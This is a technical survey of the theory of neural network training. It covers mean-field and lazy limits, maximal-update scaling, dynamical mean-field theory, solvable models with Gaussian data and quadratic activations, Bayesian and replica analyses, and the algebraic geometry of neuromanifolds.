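
At initialization, the weights Wᵢⱼ are independent of the outputs hⱼ, so by the law of large numbers the input to neuron i in the second layer is close to the average weight times the average output, which is the same for every i. If the weights have standard deviation 1 and the outputs have size 1, the inputs to different neurons differ by about 0.1 when N₁ = 100 and by about 0.01 when N₁ = 10,000. As N₁ goes to infinity, all neurons in the second layer compute the same function.

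Training could still separate them if they received different error signals. But the signal that reaches neuron i from above is an average over the third layer, weighted by Vₖᵢ, and these weights are independent draws too. The signals therefore also become equal. Writing δ(x) for the common signal, including the slope of the activation, gradient flow gives

dWᵢⱼ/dt = −E[δ(x) hⱼ(x)]

The right-hand side doesn't contain i, so every neuron in the second layer adds the same amount to its weight from neuron j. The random initial parts of the weights still average out, so the neurons still compute the same function a moment later. The same argument applies throughout the rest of training.

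This does not happen in a network with only two hidden layers. The signal to neuron i is the output error times its outgoing weight cᵢ, with no average over a further layer, so neurons with different cᵢ receive different updates and separate.

Nguyen and Pham prove the general result for networks with at least four layers of weights, i.i.d. initialization and constant starting biases. In each hidden layer except the first and last, all neurons compute the same function in the limit, over any fixed training time. With at least five layers of weights, two such layers are adjacent. The update of a weight between them doesn't depend on which neurons it connects, so all the weights between them (a million if each layer has 1,000 neurons) shift by the same amount.

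The uniform shift holds for standard fully connected and convolutional networks without weight decay. Weight decay shrinks each weight in proportion to its size, so the shifts differ, but the neurons still compute the same function. Random initial biases weaken the collapse because neurons with different biases can behave differently.

Because of the collapse, everything the later layers receive passes through a single number, the common input Z(x), so a classifier with ten outputs would have to compute all ten scores from that number. Starting weights are commonly chosen to average zero. With such weights, tanh activations and no biases, Z(x) and all the slopes of the loss start at zero, so the infinitely wide network with three hidden layers never begins to train.

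Araújo and co-authors first noticed this degeneracy and used it to obtain their limit, since weights in different layers evolve independently. The degeneracy depends on both the scaling and the starting weights, so changing either can avoid it.

### When deeper networks reach a global minimum

With two hidden layers, the neurons can differ, and Nguyen and Pham prove that training reaches the lowest possible loss under certain conditions. Their proof examines the middle weights. For an error slope e(x), which is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, gradient flow gives

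dWᵢⱼ/dt = −E[e(x) cᵢ σ′(Zᵢ(x)) σ(wⱼ·x)]

If training has stopped, this average is zero for every j. If the first-layer weight vectors also cover all of space, the function e(x)cᵢσ′(Zᵢ(x)) has zero correlation with every function that a first-layer neuron could compute. For activations such as tanh, combinations of these neuron functions can approximate any reasonable function, so only the zero function is uncorrelated with all of them. If cᵢ is nonzero and σ′ is never zero, then e(x) must be zero on essentially every input.

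If the loss is convex in the output, a zero slope means the network has the lowest loss any function could achieve. The theorem also covers nonconvex losses, for which it gives zero loss if the input determines the right answer and the slope is zero only where the loss is zero.

The theorem's conditions fill the gaps in this argument:

- The starting distribution of the first-layer weights must cover all of space. As with one hidden layer, they then still cover it at every finite time.
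- The weights must converge, and the speeds of all the middle weights must approach zero together. This deals with the possibility that some directions empty out as time goes to infinity.
- If the last layer is trained, the starting loss must be lower than that of a network whose last-layer weights are all zero. Since training never raises the loss, the weights cᵢ can't all shrink to zero.

The activations must also be smooth and bounded, and the loss must have bounded slopes.

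Sirignano and Spiliopoulos reach a similar conclusion for squared error without requiring the weights to cover all of space. They assume the activation is analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point, as the sigmoid does. If the error is then uncorrelated with the neurons in one small region of weight space, it is uncorrelated with all possible neurons. Like Chizat and Bach, they must assume that the distribution of weights converges. They must also assume that its limit is spread out enough to have a density.

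With three or more hidden layers and i.i.d. initial weights, this reasoning fails at the collapsed layer. That layer supplies only one function, and an error can be uncorrelated with one function and still be large. Nguyen and Pham restore the argument at any depth by using correlated initial weights with a property they call bidirectional diversity. Roughly, the neurons must be diverse in their whole patterns of connections to the neighbouring layers, and training preserves this diversity from the first hidden layer to the last.

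They also describe an architectural solution by Fang and co-authors. A skip connection carries the first layer's outputs directly to the second-to-last layer, so their diversity doesn't have to pass through the middle of the network. The theorem for this architecture requires a convex loss. None of these results establishes how long training takes, and engineers don't use the correlated initializations.

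### The lazy regime

The limits so far divide by the width in every layer. Dividing by its square root instead leads to the lazy regime, in which the weights barely move, as a network without activation functions already illustrates. Give each of N neurons two weights, u and v, and let the network multiply its input by

z = (1/√N) Σ uᵢvᵢ or z = (1/N) Σ uᵢvᵢ

The input is always 1, the target is 1 and z starts at zero. With every speed multiplied by N in the second case, both versions obey

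dz/dt = S(1 − z)

where S is the average of u² + v² over the neurons. If S starts at 2, the conserved quantity S² − 4z²/N makes it end at √(4 + 4/N) in the first case. In the second case, S² − 4z² is constant and S ends at √8. The increase in S during training is:

| Number of neurons | Dividing by √N | Dividing by N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 41% |

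When S hardly changes, the equation for z is linear, and z approaches its target exponentially like a single linear neuron.

The same happens in wide networks with any number of layers and with activation functions. S is the simplest case of the neural tangent kernel. For two inputs, this kernel is the sum over all weights of the product of the two outputs' slopes with respect to each weight. In the lazy regime the kernel keeps its starting value, so the equation for the network's output is closed and linear, and the error splits into components that each decay exponentially at their own rate. We can therefore solve the training of a deep nonlinear network exactly in this regime, but only because its hidden features stay as they were at the start.

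Rescaling a network's output, as well as widening the network, can lead to this regime. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network of 200 ReLU neurons learns to imitate one with three. When they multiply the output by 0.1, the weights grow and gather around the directions of the three target neurons. When they multiply it by 30, the weights barely move, although the loss still falls. Huang and Deng call the change between these behaviours a crossover and note that whether it is ever sharp depends on the model.

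In 2019 it was unclear how much of deep learning's success a fixed kernel could explain. That year, Arora, Du and colleagues computed the exact tangent kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network and reached about 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This was a record for a pure kernel method but about six percentage points below a comparable finite network. Networks of the time scored far higher than either when trained with the usual techniques. The lazy regime may still describe some practical training, since Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model stays close to it.

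### Keeping feature learning at any depth

Deep networks can avoid both the collapse of the middle layers and the lazy regime. The solution, which Simon and colleagues trace to Geiger and co-authors in 2020 and Yang and Hu in 2021, is to keep the ordinary starting size, about 1/√N, for the weights between hidden layers and reduce the final-layer weights to about 1/N. With suitable learning rates, the activations in every layer then change noticeably however wide the network is. Yang and Hu called this the maximal update parametrization.

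It works because random weights and trained changes add up differently. A neuron receives inputs from N neurons. If each weight has size s and a random sign, the total is about s√N, because most of the contributions cancel. Changes made by training tend to line up with the activations, so N changes of size s add up to about sN. With layers of 10,000 neurons, and counting any factor such as 1/N as part of the weight, typical sizes for a weight between two hidden layers are:

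| Scaling | Starting weight | Change during training | Neuron's starting input | Change in that input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Dividing by the width in every layer | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Maximal update | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |

In the lazy regime, the neurons differ from the start but hardly change. Dividing by the width in every layer lets their inputs change but averages out their random differences, which causes the collapse. Maximal-update scaling keeps the neurons different and also lets their inputs change. Individual weights between hidden layers change by only about 1%, but together they can change a neuron's input by as much as its original size.

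The output of such a network starts close to zero, and exactly at zero in the limit, but the first training step can change it by a fixed amount. With one hidden layer, this scaling agrees with the mean-field limit because there are no weights between hidden layers.

Maximal-update scaling also makes large networks easier to tune. The best learning rate usually changes with width, so engineers have to search for it again at each size, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. Under this scaling, sufficiently wide networks of different widths train in nearly the same way, and the best settings for a small network remain nearly the best for a large one. Yang, Hu and colleagues showed this in 2022 by tuning a language model with 40 million parameters and using the same settings for one with 6.7 billion. The larger model did better than the published GPT-3 model of the same size, and the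 tuning took only 7% as much compute as training the larger model once.

### Equations that remember the whole of training

Maximal-update scaling keeps the random starting weights important, which makes the limit harder to describe. The same random matrix connects two hidden layers throughout training. It carries activations forward, and its transpose carries error signals back. As a result, a neuron's random inputs at different times are correlated. A change in one neuron also affects the next layer, whose response later returns to that neuron through the same weights. The current distribution of activations is therefore not enough to predict the next step.

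Dynamical mean-field theory deals with this kind of memory. Montanari and Urbani used it for networks with one hidden layer, where the lasting randomness comes from a fixed training set. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2026), in *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions*, a tutorial, introduce the method with N numbers h₁, …, h_N that influence one another through a fixed random matrix A:

dh/dt = −(1/√N) A h + j(t)

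The entries of A are Gaussian, A is symmetric, and j(t) is an external push. For large N, one no longer follows each number but solves for two functions of two times:

- the correlation C(t, t′), which is the average of hᵢ(t)hᵢ(t′) over all i
- the response R(t, t′), which is the average effect on hᵢ(t) of a small push to hᵢ at the earlier time t′

To derive their equations, Bordelon and Pehlevan add one more variable, h₀. It receives small random contributions from all the others, which add up to Gaussian noise u(t) with correlation C(t, t′). It also disturbs each of the others by an amount of order 1/√N. They pass these disturbances back to it through the same couplings, and the N small effects add up to one that doesn't vanish. Since the new variable is no different from the old ones, each of them obeys

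dh/dt = u(t) + ∫ R(t, t′) h(t′) dt′ + j(t)

where the integral runs over all earlier times t′. The N coupled equations have become one equation with random noise and a memory of its own past.

Solving this equation requires C and R, but both are averages over its solutions. C and R must therefore be self-consistent, meaning that the solutions they produce average back to the same C and R. Because the future can't affect the past, one can in principle compute them step by step from the start of training. In this example, R obeys an equation of its own, and solving it gives Wigner's semicircle law, a classic formula for the eigenvalues of a large random matrix. Bordelon and Pehlevan compare this result with a matrix of 8,000 rows and find close agreement.

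Describing a deep network requires many more of these functions. For each hidden layer, Bordelon and Pehlevan's 2022 theory tracks the correlation between the activations for any two training examples at any two times. It also tracks the same correlations for the backpropagated error signals, along with the response functions. The correlations determine the tangent kernel, which changes during training because the features do.

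For a deep linear network, the effective random process stays Gaussian. Its averages and correlations determine it completely, so the theory reduces to matrix equations. The tutorial covers only examples of this kind. With a nonlinear activation function, the memory term contains nonlinear functions of the neuron's own past, and the process is no longer Gaussian. There is then generally no formula for an average such as that of σ(h(t))σ(h(t′)), so one has to estimate it by simulating many random histories of a neuron and averaging over them (Monte Carlo sampling). The 2022 theory alternates between sampling histories with the current correlations and updating the correlations from the samples, until the two agree.

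The infinite-width equations are closed and exact, but storing their solution can take fifty times as much memory as storing the weights of a finite network that they approximate. With 100 training examples and 1,000 time steps, the correlation function for one layer's activations has about five billion distinct values, while two layers of 10,000 neurons have 100 million weights between them. The equations are still useful for deriving general properties and for cases in which they simplify, but they don't give a short formula for how a deep nonlinear network learns.

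### Infinitely many layers

Depth can go to infinity too. The theory mostly concerns residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to a running state instead of replacing it:

new state = old state + s × (output of the layer)

Most modern language models have this structure. Without a small factor s, the state would grow with depth. The choice of s matters for the same reason that the scaling of weights with width does. In a network with 100 layers, s = 1/100 makes random, unrelated corrections of size 1 add up to about 0.1, while corrections in the same direction add up to 1. With s = 1/√100, the random corrections add up to about 1.

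Simon and colleagues describe the two resulting limits. If s is 1/depth, the state changes smoothly from layer to layer, and in the limit it follows a differential equation with depth in the role of time. If s is 1/√depth, the state moves more like a particle in a random walk and follows a differential equation with random noise.

The smooth limit has received more attention recently, including from Chizat (2025) and Chaintron et al. (2026). Chizat proved that if the dimension of the running state stays fixed, the training dynamics approach the same limit for any number of hidden neurons per residual block. This is because averaging over many blocks has the same effect as averaging over many neurons.

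The choice between the limits also matters in practice. In 2025 experiments by Dey and co-authors, cited by Simon and colleagues, transformers, the architecture behind most language models, reached qualitatively different solutions under the two scalings. Simon and colleagues say it isn't yet clear which limit is more important to study. Transformers also have other sizes that can grow, such as the number of attention heads, the text length and the number of expert subnetworks, and theorists are still working out how these limits interact.

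## Exact results for special data, activations and learners

Theorists can also simplify the equations without taking the width to infinity, by choosing data with a simple hidden structure, using activation functions that keep the algebra short, or replacing gradient descent with an ideal learner.

### Gaussian data and a few directions

A multi-index target generalises the single-index target by depending on the input's components along several directions instead of one. Simon and colleagues list multi-index models, along with deep linear networks, among the settings that theorists can solve. The solutions usually assume Gaussian inputs, for a reason that can be seen with a single neuron.

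Let the input x have d independent Gaussian coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1. The network is a single neuron σ(w·x), the target is g(w\*·x), and both w and w\* have length 1. The loss depends on x only through w·x and w\*·x. These are jointly Gaussian, and their distribution depends only on the overlap m = w·w\*, so the average loss over the d-dimensional data is a function of m alone.

Hermite polynomials (x, x² − 1, x³ − 3x and so on) make that function explicit. If we write σ and g as sums of these polynomials, terms of different degrees don't interact, and the terms of degree k contribute cₖmᵏ to the average product of output and target, for some constant cₖ. Gradient flow on half the squared error, with w held at length 1, then gives a closed equation:

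dm/dt = (1 − m²)(c₁ + 2c₂m + 3c₃m² + …)

A random direction in d dimensions is almost perpendicular to w\*, with m around 1/√d. The time the neuron takes to find w\* therefore depends largely on the information exponent, the lowest degree that appears in g, not counting the constant term. For d = 10,000, m starts near 0.01. If the right-hand side is simply (1 − m²)mᵏ⁻¹, where k is the information exponent, m reaches 0.5 at time 0.5 for k = 1, 4.1 for k = 2, 99 for k = 3 and 5,000 for k = 4.

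With p neurons and r relevant directions, one has to follow pr overlaps between neurons and directions, p(p + 1)/2 overlaps among the neurons, and p outgoing weights. None of these counts grows with d. But a closed equation can still be hard to analyse, as *When Both Layers Learn* illustrates with two ReLU neurons and the linear target a·x. The network computes

v₁ReLU(w₁·x) − v₂ReLU(w₂·x)

Seven numbers describe its training on unlimited Gaussian data. Because z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), it can fit the target exactly with one neuron pointing along a and the other pointing the opposite way. But if both point along a, with v₁w₁ = (c + 1)a and v₂w₂ = ca for some positive c, the output is ReLU(a·x), which is correct for half the inputs and zero for the rest. The gradient of the loss is zero at these points for every c, so they form a continuous family of non-strict saddles.

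The paper proves that gradient descent from small random weights avoids these saddles and converges to the target, using a number of examples proportional to d. The neurons first align with a, then grow, and finally converge, with the error shrinking by a constant factor per step. The proof assumes v₁ and v₂ start positive, which gives the two neurons opposite signs. In experiments with random signs, training got stuck only when both neurons had the same sign, which happens half the time.

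### How depth can save examples

Multi-index targets are of little use for explaining why depth helps, because networks with one hidden layer already learn them efficiently. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, therefore designed targets with a hierarchy of features. The simplest kind takes the components z of a Gaussian input along d^ε perpendicular directions, where ε is between 0 and 1. It then applies a fixed polynomial P of degree k to each component and combines the results into one number:

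h = Σ aᵢP(zᵢ) / √(d^ε)

The target output is g(h). Since h is a sum of many independent terms, it is nearly Gaussian, so the Hermite calculation for a single direction can be reused one level up.

Their main example has ε = 1/2, g = tanh and P(z) = (z² − 1) + (z³ − 3z). If d = 10,000, the target depends on 100 directions, which a learner could exploit to different degrees:

- A kernel method can't find the directions. To fit the terms of degree κ in x, it needs about d^κ examples.
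- A network with one hidden layer can find them with about d·d^ε examples, roughly one for each number needed to specify them. Its hidden layer then acts as a set of random features of the 100 components z, so it needs about 100^κ examples for degree κ.
- A network with two hidden layers can also find h. Its last layer then has to fit a function of only one variable.

The dimension of the problem falls from 10,000 to 100 to 1. Ignoring constants and small corrections, the estimated numbers of examples are:

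| Learner | Terms of degree 2 | Terms of degree 3 | Next terms, of degree 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel method | 10⁸ | 10¹² | 10²⁴ |
| One hidden layer | 10⁶ | 10⁶ | 10¹² |
| Two hidden layers | 10⁶ | 10⁶ | 10⁶ |

Dandi and colleagues prove the last row's mechanism for a class of such targets. Earlier proofs by Wang, Nichani and their co-authors had left the first layer untrained. The new theorem trains every layer, but in a way that differs a lot from ordinary training:

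- The first layer trains alone, on a new batch of examples at every step, with each neuron's weights rescaled to length 1.
- The second layer starts afresh and takes a single large step, which a correction called preconditioning adjusts for correlations between the first layer's outputs.
- The last layer is fitted by ridge regression, a form of linear regression with a penalty on large weights.

Without preconditioning, the second step would need about d^(2kε) examples, or 10¹² here, as many as the shallow network needs for the degree-6 terms. The theorem also requires each hidden layer to have more than d^(kε) neurons, which is over a million here.

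The theorem also places conditions on the target. The weights aᵢ must all equal 1, P must have information exponent 2, and g must have information exponent 1 and no Hermite terms of degrees 2 to k. Tanh has a term of degree 3, so the theorem as stated does not cover the main example. Dandi and colleagues regard the condition on Hermite terms as a technical consequence of setting the aᵢ equal, and expect the result to hold more widely.

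Their simulations give some support to that expectation. They trained the layers in order on a tanh target of this kind, using ordinary gradient descent without the theorem's special steps. The network with two hidden layers began to learn at around d^1.5 examples and went on to reach a lower error than is possible with one hidden layer. Training all layers jointly worked about as well, and in both cases the overlaps with z and h rose near the predicted number of examples. The rise was gradual, as expected at the low dimensions they could simulate.

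For targets with more levels, each further layer should lower the dimension again. Dandi and colleagues prove only one step of this process, that a layer finds its feature if the layers below have already found theirs perfectly. They note that their argument excludes some targets, such as the sign of the product of three different features h₁, h₂ and h₃, because the information exponent is too high.

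*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) extends the idea to functions of bits. In its hierarchical staircase functions, each high-degree term is built from a constant number of lower-degree terms, and a deep network can learn these functions efficiently one level at a time. This proof also analyzes layer-by-layer training, with each example used once and the weights updated by coordinate descent, one coordinate at a time.

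Ren, Zhou and Ge used a mean-field limit with more than one hidden layer to prove another kind of separation. Their target depends only on the length of the input vector. Networks with one hidden layer and polynomially many neurons cannot approximate it to high accuracy, whatever their weights, but a deeper network of polynomial size can learn it efficiently. In the work of Dandi and colleagues, the shallow network struggles instead because it has too few examples.

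### Quadratic activations

If the activation is σ(z) = z² and every outgoing weight is fixed at 1, a network with one hidden layer computes

f(x) = Σ (wᵢ·x)² = xᵀMx, where M = WᵀW

The matrix M plays the part that the end-to-end matrix plays in a linear network. Writing L′ for the matrix of slopes of the loss with respect to M, gradient flow gives dW/dt = −2WL′, and so

dM/dt = −2(ML′ + L′M)

This equation is closed for every initialization and every width. It doesn't require balance, because there is no second weight matrix whose size M would leave undetermined.

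With squared error, L′ contains fourth moments of the data, which have a simple form when the data are Gaussian. In that case, if the target is xᵀM\*x and the loss is half the average squared error, L′ = 2D + tr(D)I, where D = M − M\* and tr(D) is the sum of the diagonal entries of D. Because of the trace, changing one component of M still changes the slopes for all the others.

*Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) gives conditions under which the components separate. The paper considers any model whose output is quadratic in the weights, which includes the two-weight linear network uvx as well as networks with quadratic activations. If the data don't couple a set of perpendicular components, and M starts as a combination of them, the strength z of each component obeys

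dz/dt = 2z(γ − κz)

where γ and κ are constants that depend on the data. This is the S-shaped growth of deep linear networks again. For a quadratic activation, the conditions hold if each input has only one nonzero coordinate and M starts diagonal. Standard Gaussian inputs violate them when there is more than one component, because of the trace.

Under this restriction, a network of any width can represent only quadratic functions. Rotating the hidden layer leaves M unchanged, so the individual neurons of a target network cannot be recovered from any amount of data.

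### Summing a series of diagrams

*Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* goes beyond quadratic models by expanding the loss in powers of the training time t. Each coefficient is a derivative of the loss at the start of training, averaged over random Gaussian weights. If the loss is a polynomial in the weights, one can compute these averages exactly, using diagrams similar to Feynman's to track the terms. For large models, only some of the terms matter. The paper finds a recurrence for them, turns it into a partial differential equation, and solves the equation to sum the series.

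The case it solves completely fits a p×p matrix M = Σ uₖuₖᵀ, a sum of H terms, to the identity matrix. We can check the main features of this solution without diagrams, because M obeys the closed equation for quadratic networks. With half the sum of squared errors as the loss, each eigenvalue μ of M follows

dμ/dt = 4μ(1 − μ)

and rises to 1 unless it starts at zero. At least p − H eigenvalues do start at zero if H is smaller than p, and each of them leaves a loss of ½. For p = 512 and H = 256, training therefore ends with a loss of 128. The paper's formula gives the whole average loss curve for any ratio of H to p, and it closely matched experiments at p = 512 with H = 256, 512 and 1,024.

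The diagrams are more useful when each term is a product of more than two weights, because no closed matrix equation is available in that case. For symmetric products of four weights, the paper gives a formula that works for gradient ascent, which runs training backwards and increases the loss, but fails for gradient descent. Under gradient ascent, the loss either levels off or becomes infinite in finite time, depending on the size of the starting weights.

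Explicit results also exist for a model that learns to output zero. For large symmetric models with products of four weights, the loss falls in proportion to t^(−4/3). If the factors in each product have separate weights and there are enough terms, the loss falls exponentially. This difference is linked to the lazy regime, which the paper finds in the model with separate weights but not in the symmetric one.

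In principle, the method also applies to deep networks with polynomial activations, but the paper does not carry out that calculation. It also does not prove that its way of summing the series is valid in general, and relies instead on agreement with experiments in the cases it solves.

### Nonlinear gates that do not learn

Another option is to keep the nonlinearity but stop it from depending on the weights. Li and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Globally Gated Deep Linear Networks*, give every neuron M separate sets of incoming weights. The network multiplies the contribution of set m by a gate gₘ(x), a fixed function of the input that all neurons share. With one hidden layer of N neurons, the output is proportional to

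Σᵢ Σₘ aₘᵢ gₘ(x)(wᵢ·x)

The output can be highly nonlinear in the input x, but for any fixed x, the network is a deep linear network. Multiplying it out gives a sum of terms, each an input coordinate times one gate per hidden layer. This gives the exact number of generic examples that a wide enough network can fit. With 100 inputs and 10 gates, that number is 1,000 for one hidden layer, 5,500 for two and 22,000 for three.

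A ReLU neuron is also a linear neuron with a gate, but its gate depends on its own weights. The closed equation for path products holds only while these gates stay fixed. *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (2026), from October, looks for smaller sets of quantities that close. In the two-weight network with output u = aw and target 2, it follows K = a² + w² along with the output:

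du/dt = −(u − 2)K, dK/dt = −4u(u − 2)

These two equations need no conserved quantity. The paper also demonstrates exact closure in a network with one hidden layer of 240 ReLU neurons. The network's kernel changes during training, so it is outside the lazy regime. None of its neurons switches on or off during training.

All neurons with the same on/off pattern receive the same error signal r, so their weights obey da/dt = −r·w and dw/dt = −ar. The sums of a², aw and wwᵀ over these neurons therefore follow a closed system of equations. With 10 inputs, that is 66 numbers for each pattern, however many neurons share it. When a neuron's pattern changes, it joins a different group, and the sums alone don't determine when that will happen.

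### Replacing training with Bayesian inference

One can also study a Bayesian learner, which avoids having to follow the weights through training. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights, and raises the probability of weights that fit the data. It then predicts by averaging the network's outputs over the resulting distribution, called the posterior. Its predictions don't depend on starting weights or learning rates, but the analysis gives no information about how long training takes.

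For an infinitely wide network with a fixed number of examples, the usual Gaussian prior leads to a kernel method with a fixed kernel. The proportional limit instead lets the width N and the number of examples P grow together at a fixed ratio, which leaves room for the data to change the kernel. The average prediction for a new input x has the form

kᵀK⁻¹Y

where K contains the kernel values between training examples, k contains those between x and the training examples, and Y contains the right answers.

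In earlier work on deep linear networks, Li and Sompolinsky found that the data only rescale the kernel. The scale factor cancels between k and K⁻¹, so the average prediction is the same as at infinite width. Width and depth affect only how much the predictions vary around that average. Hanin and Zlokapa derived exact formulas for deep linear networks with one output at any finite width, depth and number of examples. When there are many examples, the posterior depends on an effective depth, the number of hidden layers times the number of examples divided by the width. Five hidden layers and 1,000 examples give an effective depth of 5 at width 1,000, but only 0.05 at width 100,000.

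For networks with gates, Li and Sompolinsky obtain an M×M matrix instead of a single factor. The matrix rescales pairs of gates differently, which changes the shape of the kernel and therefore the average prediction. They tested this on a task generated by a ReLU network that relied mainly on one fifth of the inputs. The student network had 50 gates, each responding to one fifth of the inputs. Narrow networks strengthened the ten relevant gates and made smaller errors than wide ones. When the target used all the inputs equally, wider networks did better.

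They describe this as the first exact solution of learning for a family of nonlinear networks with finite width. Its equations agree closely with simulations that sample from the posterior by adding noise to training. For ordinary gradient descent, the equations reproduce the trends but not always the values. The network can strengthen or weaken existing gates but cannot create new ones.

### A multilayer perceptron near interpolation

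*Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) analyzes networks that both use ordinary activation functions and learn features. A "teacher" network with random weights generates the target outputs, with some noise added. The learner knows the teacher's architecture and the distribution of its weights, but not the weights. Every hidden width is proportional to the input dimension d, and the number of examples is αd², so the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of weights. With d = 200 and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the first layer has 20,000 weights, and α = 3 means 120,000 examples.

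Two phases appear as α grows because the terms in the teacher's Hermite expansion have different numbers of coefficients. With 200 inputs, a general linear term has 200 coefficients, a quadratic one about 20,000 and a cubic one about 1.4 million. So 120,000 examples are enough to learn the linear and quadratic terms individually, but not the cubic one. In the first phase, which Barbier and colleagues call universal, the learner fits the linear and quadratic terms, and everything else acts as noise.

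But all the terms come from the same 20,000 weights, so a learner that finds the weights also gets the higher terms. This happens in the second phase, specialisation, when individual hidden neurons line up with the teacher's. Tanh has no quadratic term, so the error stays flat until specialisation begins and then drops. Neurons with larger outgoing weights specialise at smaller α. A purely quadratic network never specialises if its weights are Gaussian, because some rotations leave its function unchanged.

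The theory describes all this with overlaps between the learner's and the teacher's weights, averaged over neurons with similar outgoing weights. The number of overlaps needed grows quickly with depth, so Barbier and colleagues restrict the activation more in deeper networks:

| Hidden layers | Hermite terms the activation must lack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, apart from technical conditions | ReLU, tanh |
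| 2 | Constant and quadratic | tanh |
| 3 or more | Constant, linear and quadratic | tanh without its linear term |

They attribute these restrictions to the length of the formulas, not to a limit of the method. With two hidden layers and Gaussian outgoing weights, the first layer specialises before the second, and deeper targets need more data. The learner can recover part of the product of the two weight matrices without recovering either matrix. With three or more layers and the restricted activation, all the layers specialise at the same α.

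The derivation uses the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from physics. Barbier and colleagues conjecture that their formulas are exact for one hidden layer if the activation has no quadratic term, and they are confident of the result for three or more layers. The theory may be only approximate in the remaining cases, which involve integrals over matrices. For a purely quadratic activation in narrower networks, its equations appear to predict specialisation, which a rigorous result rules out. The two theories' values of the main quantity, the free entropy, differ by at most about 1%, and numerical error may explain the conflict.

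The numerical checks mostly use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method for sampling from the posterior. When sampling started at the teacher's weights, the errors and overlaps closely matched the predicted specialised solution for one and two hidden layers. Barbier and colleagues also replaced the Gaussian inputs with shrunken MNIST images, while a random teacher network still supplied the answers. With tanh activations, the theory again matched well except when there were few examples.

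When the sampler started from random weights, however, and the teacher's outgoing weights took only a few values, it quickly reached the error of the universal phase and stayed there for a time that grew exponentially with d, even when the specialised solution was much more probable. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, also stalled, near the universal error with tanh and near twice that error with ReLU. Giving the ReLU student five times as many neurons as its teacher reduced the error from twice the universal value to about 1.2 times that value, which is what averaging five independent samples would give. Adam did not reach the specialised solution in a reasonable time at any of the extra widths tested. For teachers with Gaussian outgoing weights, the tests did not settle whether training faces the same obstacle.

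## Algebraic geometry of the functions a network can compute

Another approach is to study the set of all functions an architecture can compute, called its neuromanifold, before considering training. When the activations are polynomial, polynomial equations and inequalities define this set, so algebraic geometry applies to it. In *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning*, Marchetti, Shahverdi and colleagues (2025) name this field neuroalgebraic geometry and argue that features of the set correspond to features of learning. Most results in the field describe the functions, or the loss over them, but not how the weights change during training.

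The equations arise because a network with a polynomial activation only adds and multiplies. If σ(z) = z², for example, the output is a polynomial in the inputs whose degree doubles with each hidden layer, and its coefficients are polynomials in the weights. A fixed architecture has a finite list of coefficients, so each function it computes is a point in a finite-dimensional space. By the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, the set of all these points is defined by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. Inequalities can appear even if the map from weights to functions involves none, just as squaring the real numbers gives only y ≥ 0.

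### Two squared neurons

A network with three inputs, two squared neurons and one output computes

f(x) = a₁(w₁·x)² + a₂(w₂·x)²

It has eight weights, three into each neuron and one out of each. As in the quadratic networks of the previous section, this equals xᵀMx, but the outgoing weights now enter the matrix too:

M = a₁w₁w₁ᵀ + a₂w₂w₂ᵀ

This symmetric 3×3 matrix has six independent entries, so the functions lie in a six-dimensional space. M is a sum of two matrices of rank at most one, so its rank is at most two. Conversely, the network can produce every symmetric matrix of rank at most two, with eigenvectors as incoming weights and eigenvalues as outgoing weights. The neuromanifold is therefore the solution set of the single equation det M = 0. If we fix the outgoing weights at 1, as before, M can't have negative eigenvalues, so describing the neuromanifold also requires inequalities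 such as M₁₁ ≥ 0.

*Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues, 2025) uses the same description for any number of neurons and any power. For higher powers, the matrices are replaced by symmetric tensors, which are arrays with more than two indices.

The dimension of the neuromanifold is the number of independent directions in which one can move from a typical point while staying in the set. One equation in six unknowns leaves five, so three of the eight weights' degrees of freedom don't affect the function. They show up in the fibres. A fibre is the set of all weight settings that compute one given function. We can double w₁ and divide a₁ by four, and do the same for the second neuron, which accounts for two dimensions. The third comes from mixing the neurons, as in

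x² + y² = ½(x + y)² + ½(x − y)²

The degree of the neuromanifold measures how curved it is. It is the number of points, including complex ones, where the neuromanifold meets a typical flat space of complementary dimension. Here that space is a line, along which det M is a cubic polynomial in one variable. The cubic has three roots, so the degree is three.

A singularity is a point with more tangent directions than a typical point. The tangent directions are those along which det M doesn't change to first order. The partial derivatives of det M are, apart from signs and factors of two, the determinants of the 2×2 submatrices of M. These all vanish exactly when M has rank one or zero, and all six directions are then tangent. A matrix of rank one needs only one neuron and the zero matrix needs none, so the singularities are exactly the functions for which fewer neurons suffice.

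Linear networks behave similarly. Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, describe their neuromanifolds as sets of matrices of bounded rank, which geometers have long understood. A linear network with three inputs, two hidden neurons and three outputs is the closest match to the example:

| | Two squared neurons, one output | Two linear neurons, three outputs |
|---|---|---|
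| Weights | 8 | 12 |
| Functions | Symmetric 3×3 matrices of rank at most 2 | All 3×3 matrices of rank at most 2 |
| Dimension of the surrounding space | 6 | 9 |
| Dimension of the neuromanifold | 5 | 8 |
| Dimension of a typical fibre | 3 | 4 |
| Degree | 3 | 3 |
| Singularities | Rank 1 or 0 | Rank 1 or 0 |

A second squared layer makes the description much harder. Suppose the two squared neurons feed two more squared neurons, whose outputs the network then combines into one number. With ℓ₁ = w₁·x and ℓ₂ = w₂·x, the output has the form

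Aℓ₁⁴ + Bℓ₁²ℓ₂² + Cℓ₂⁴

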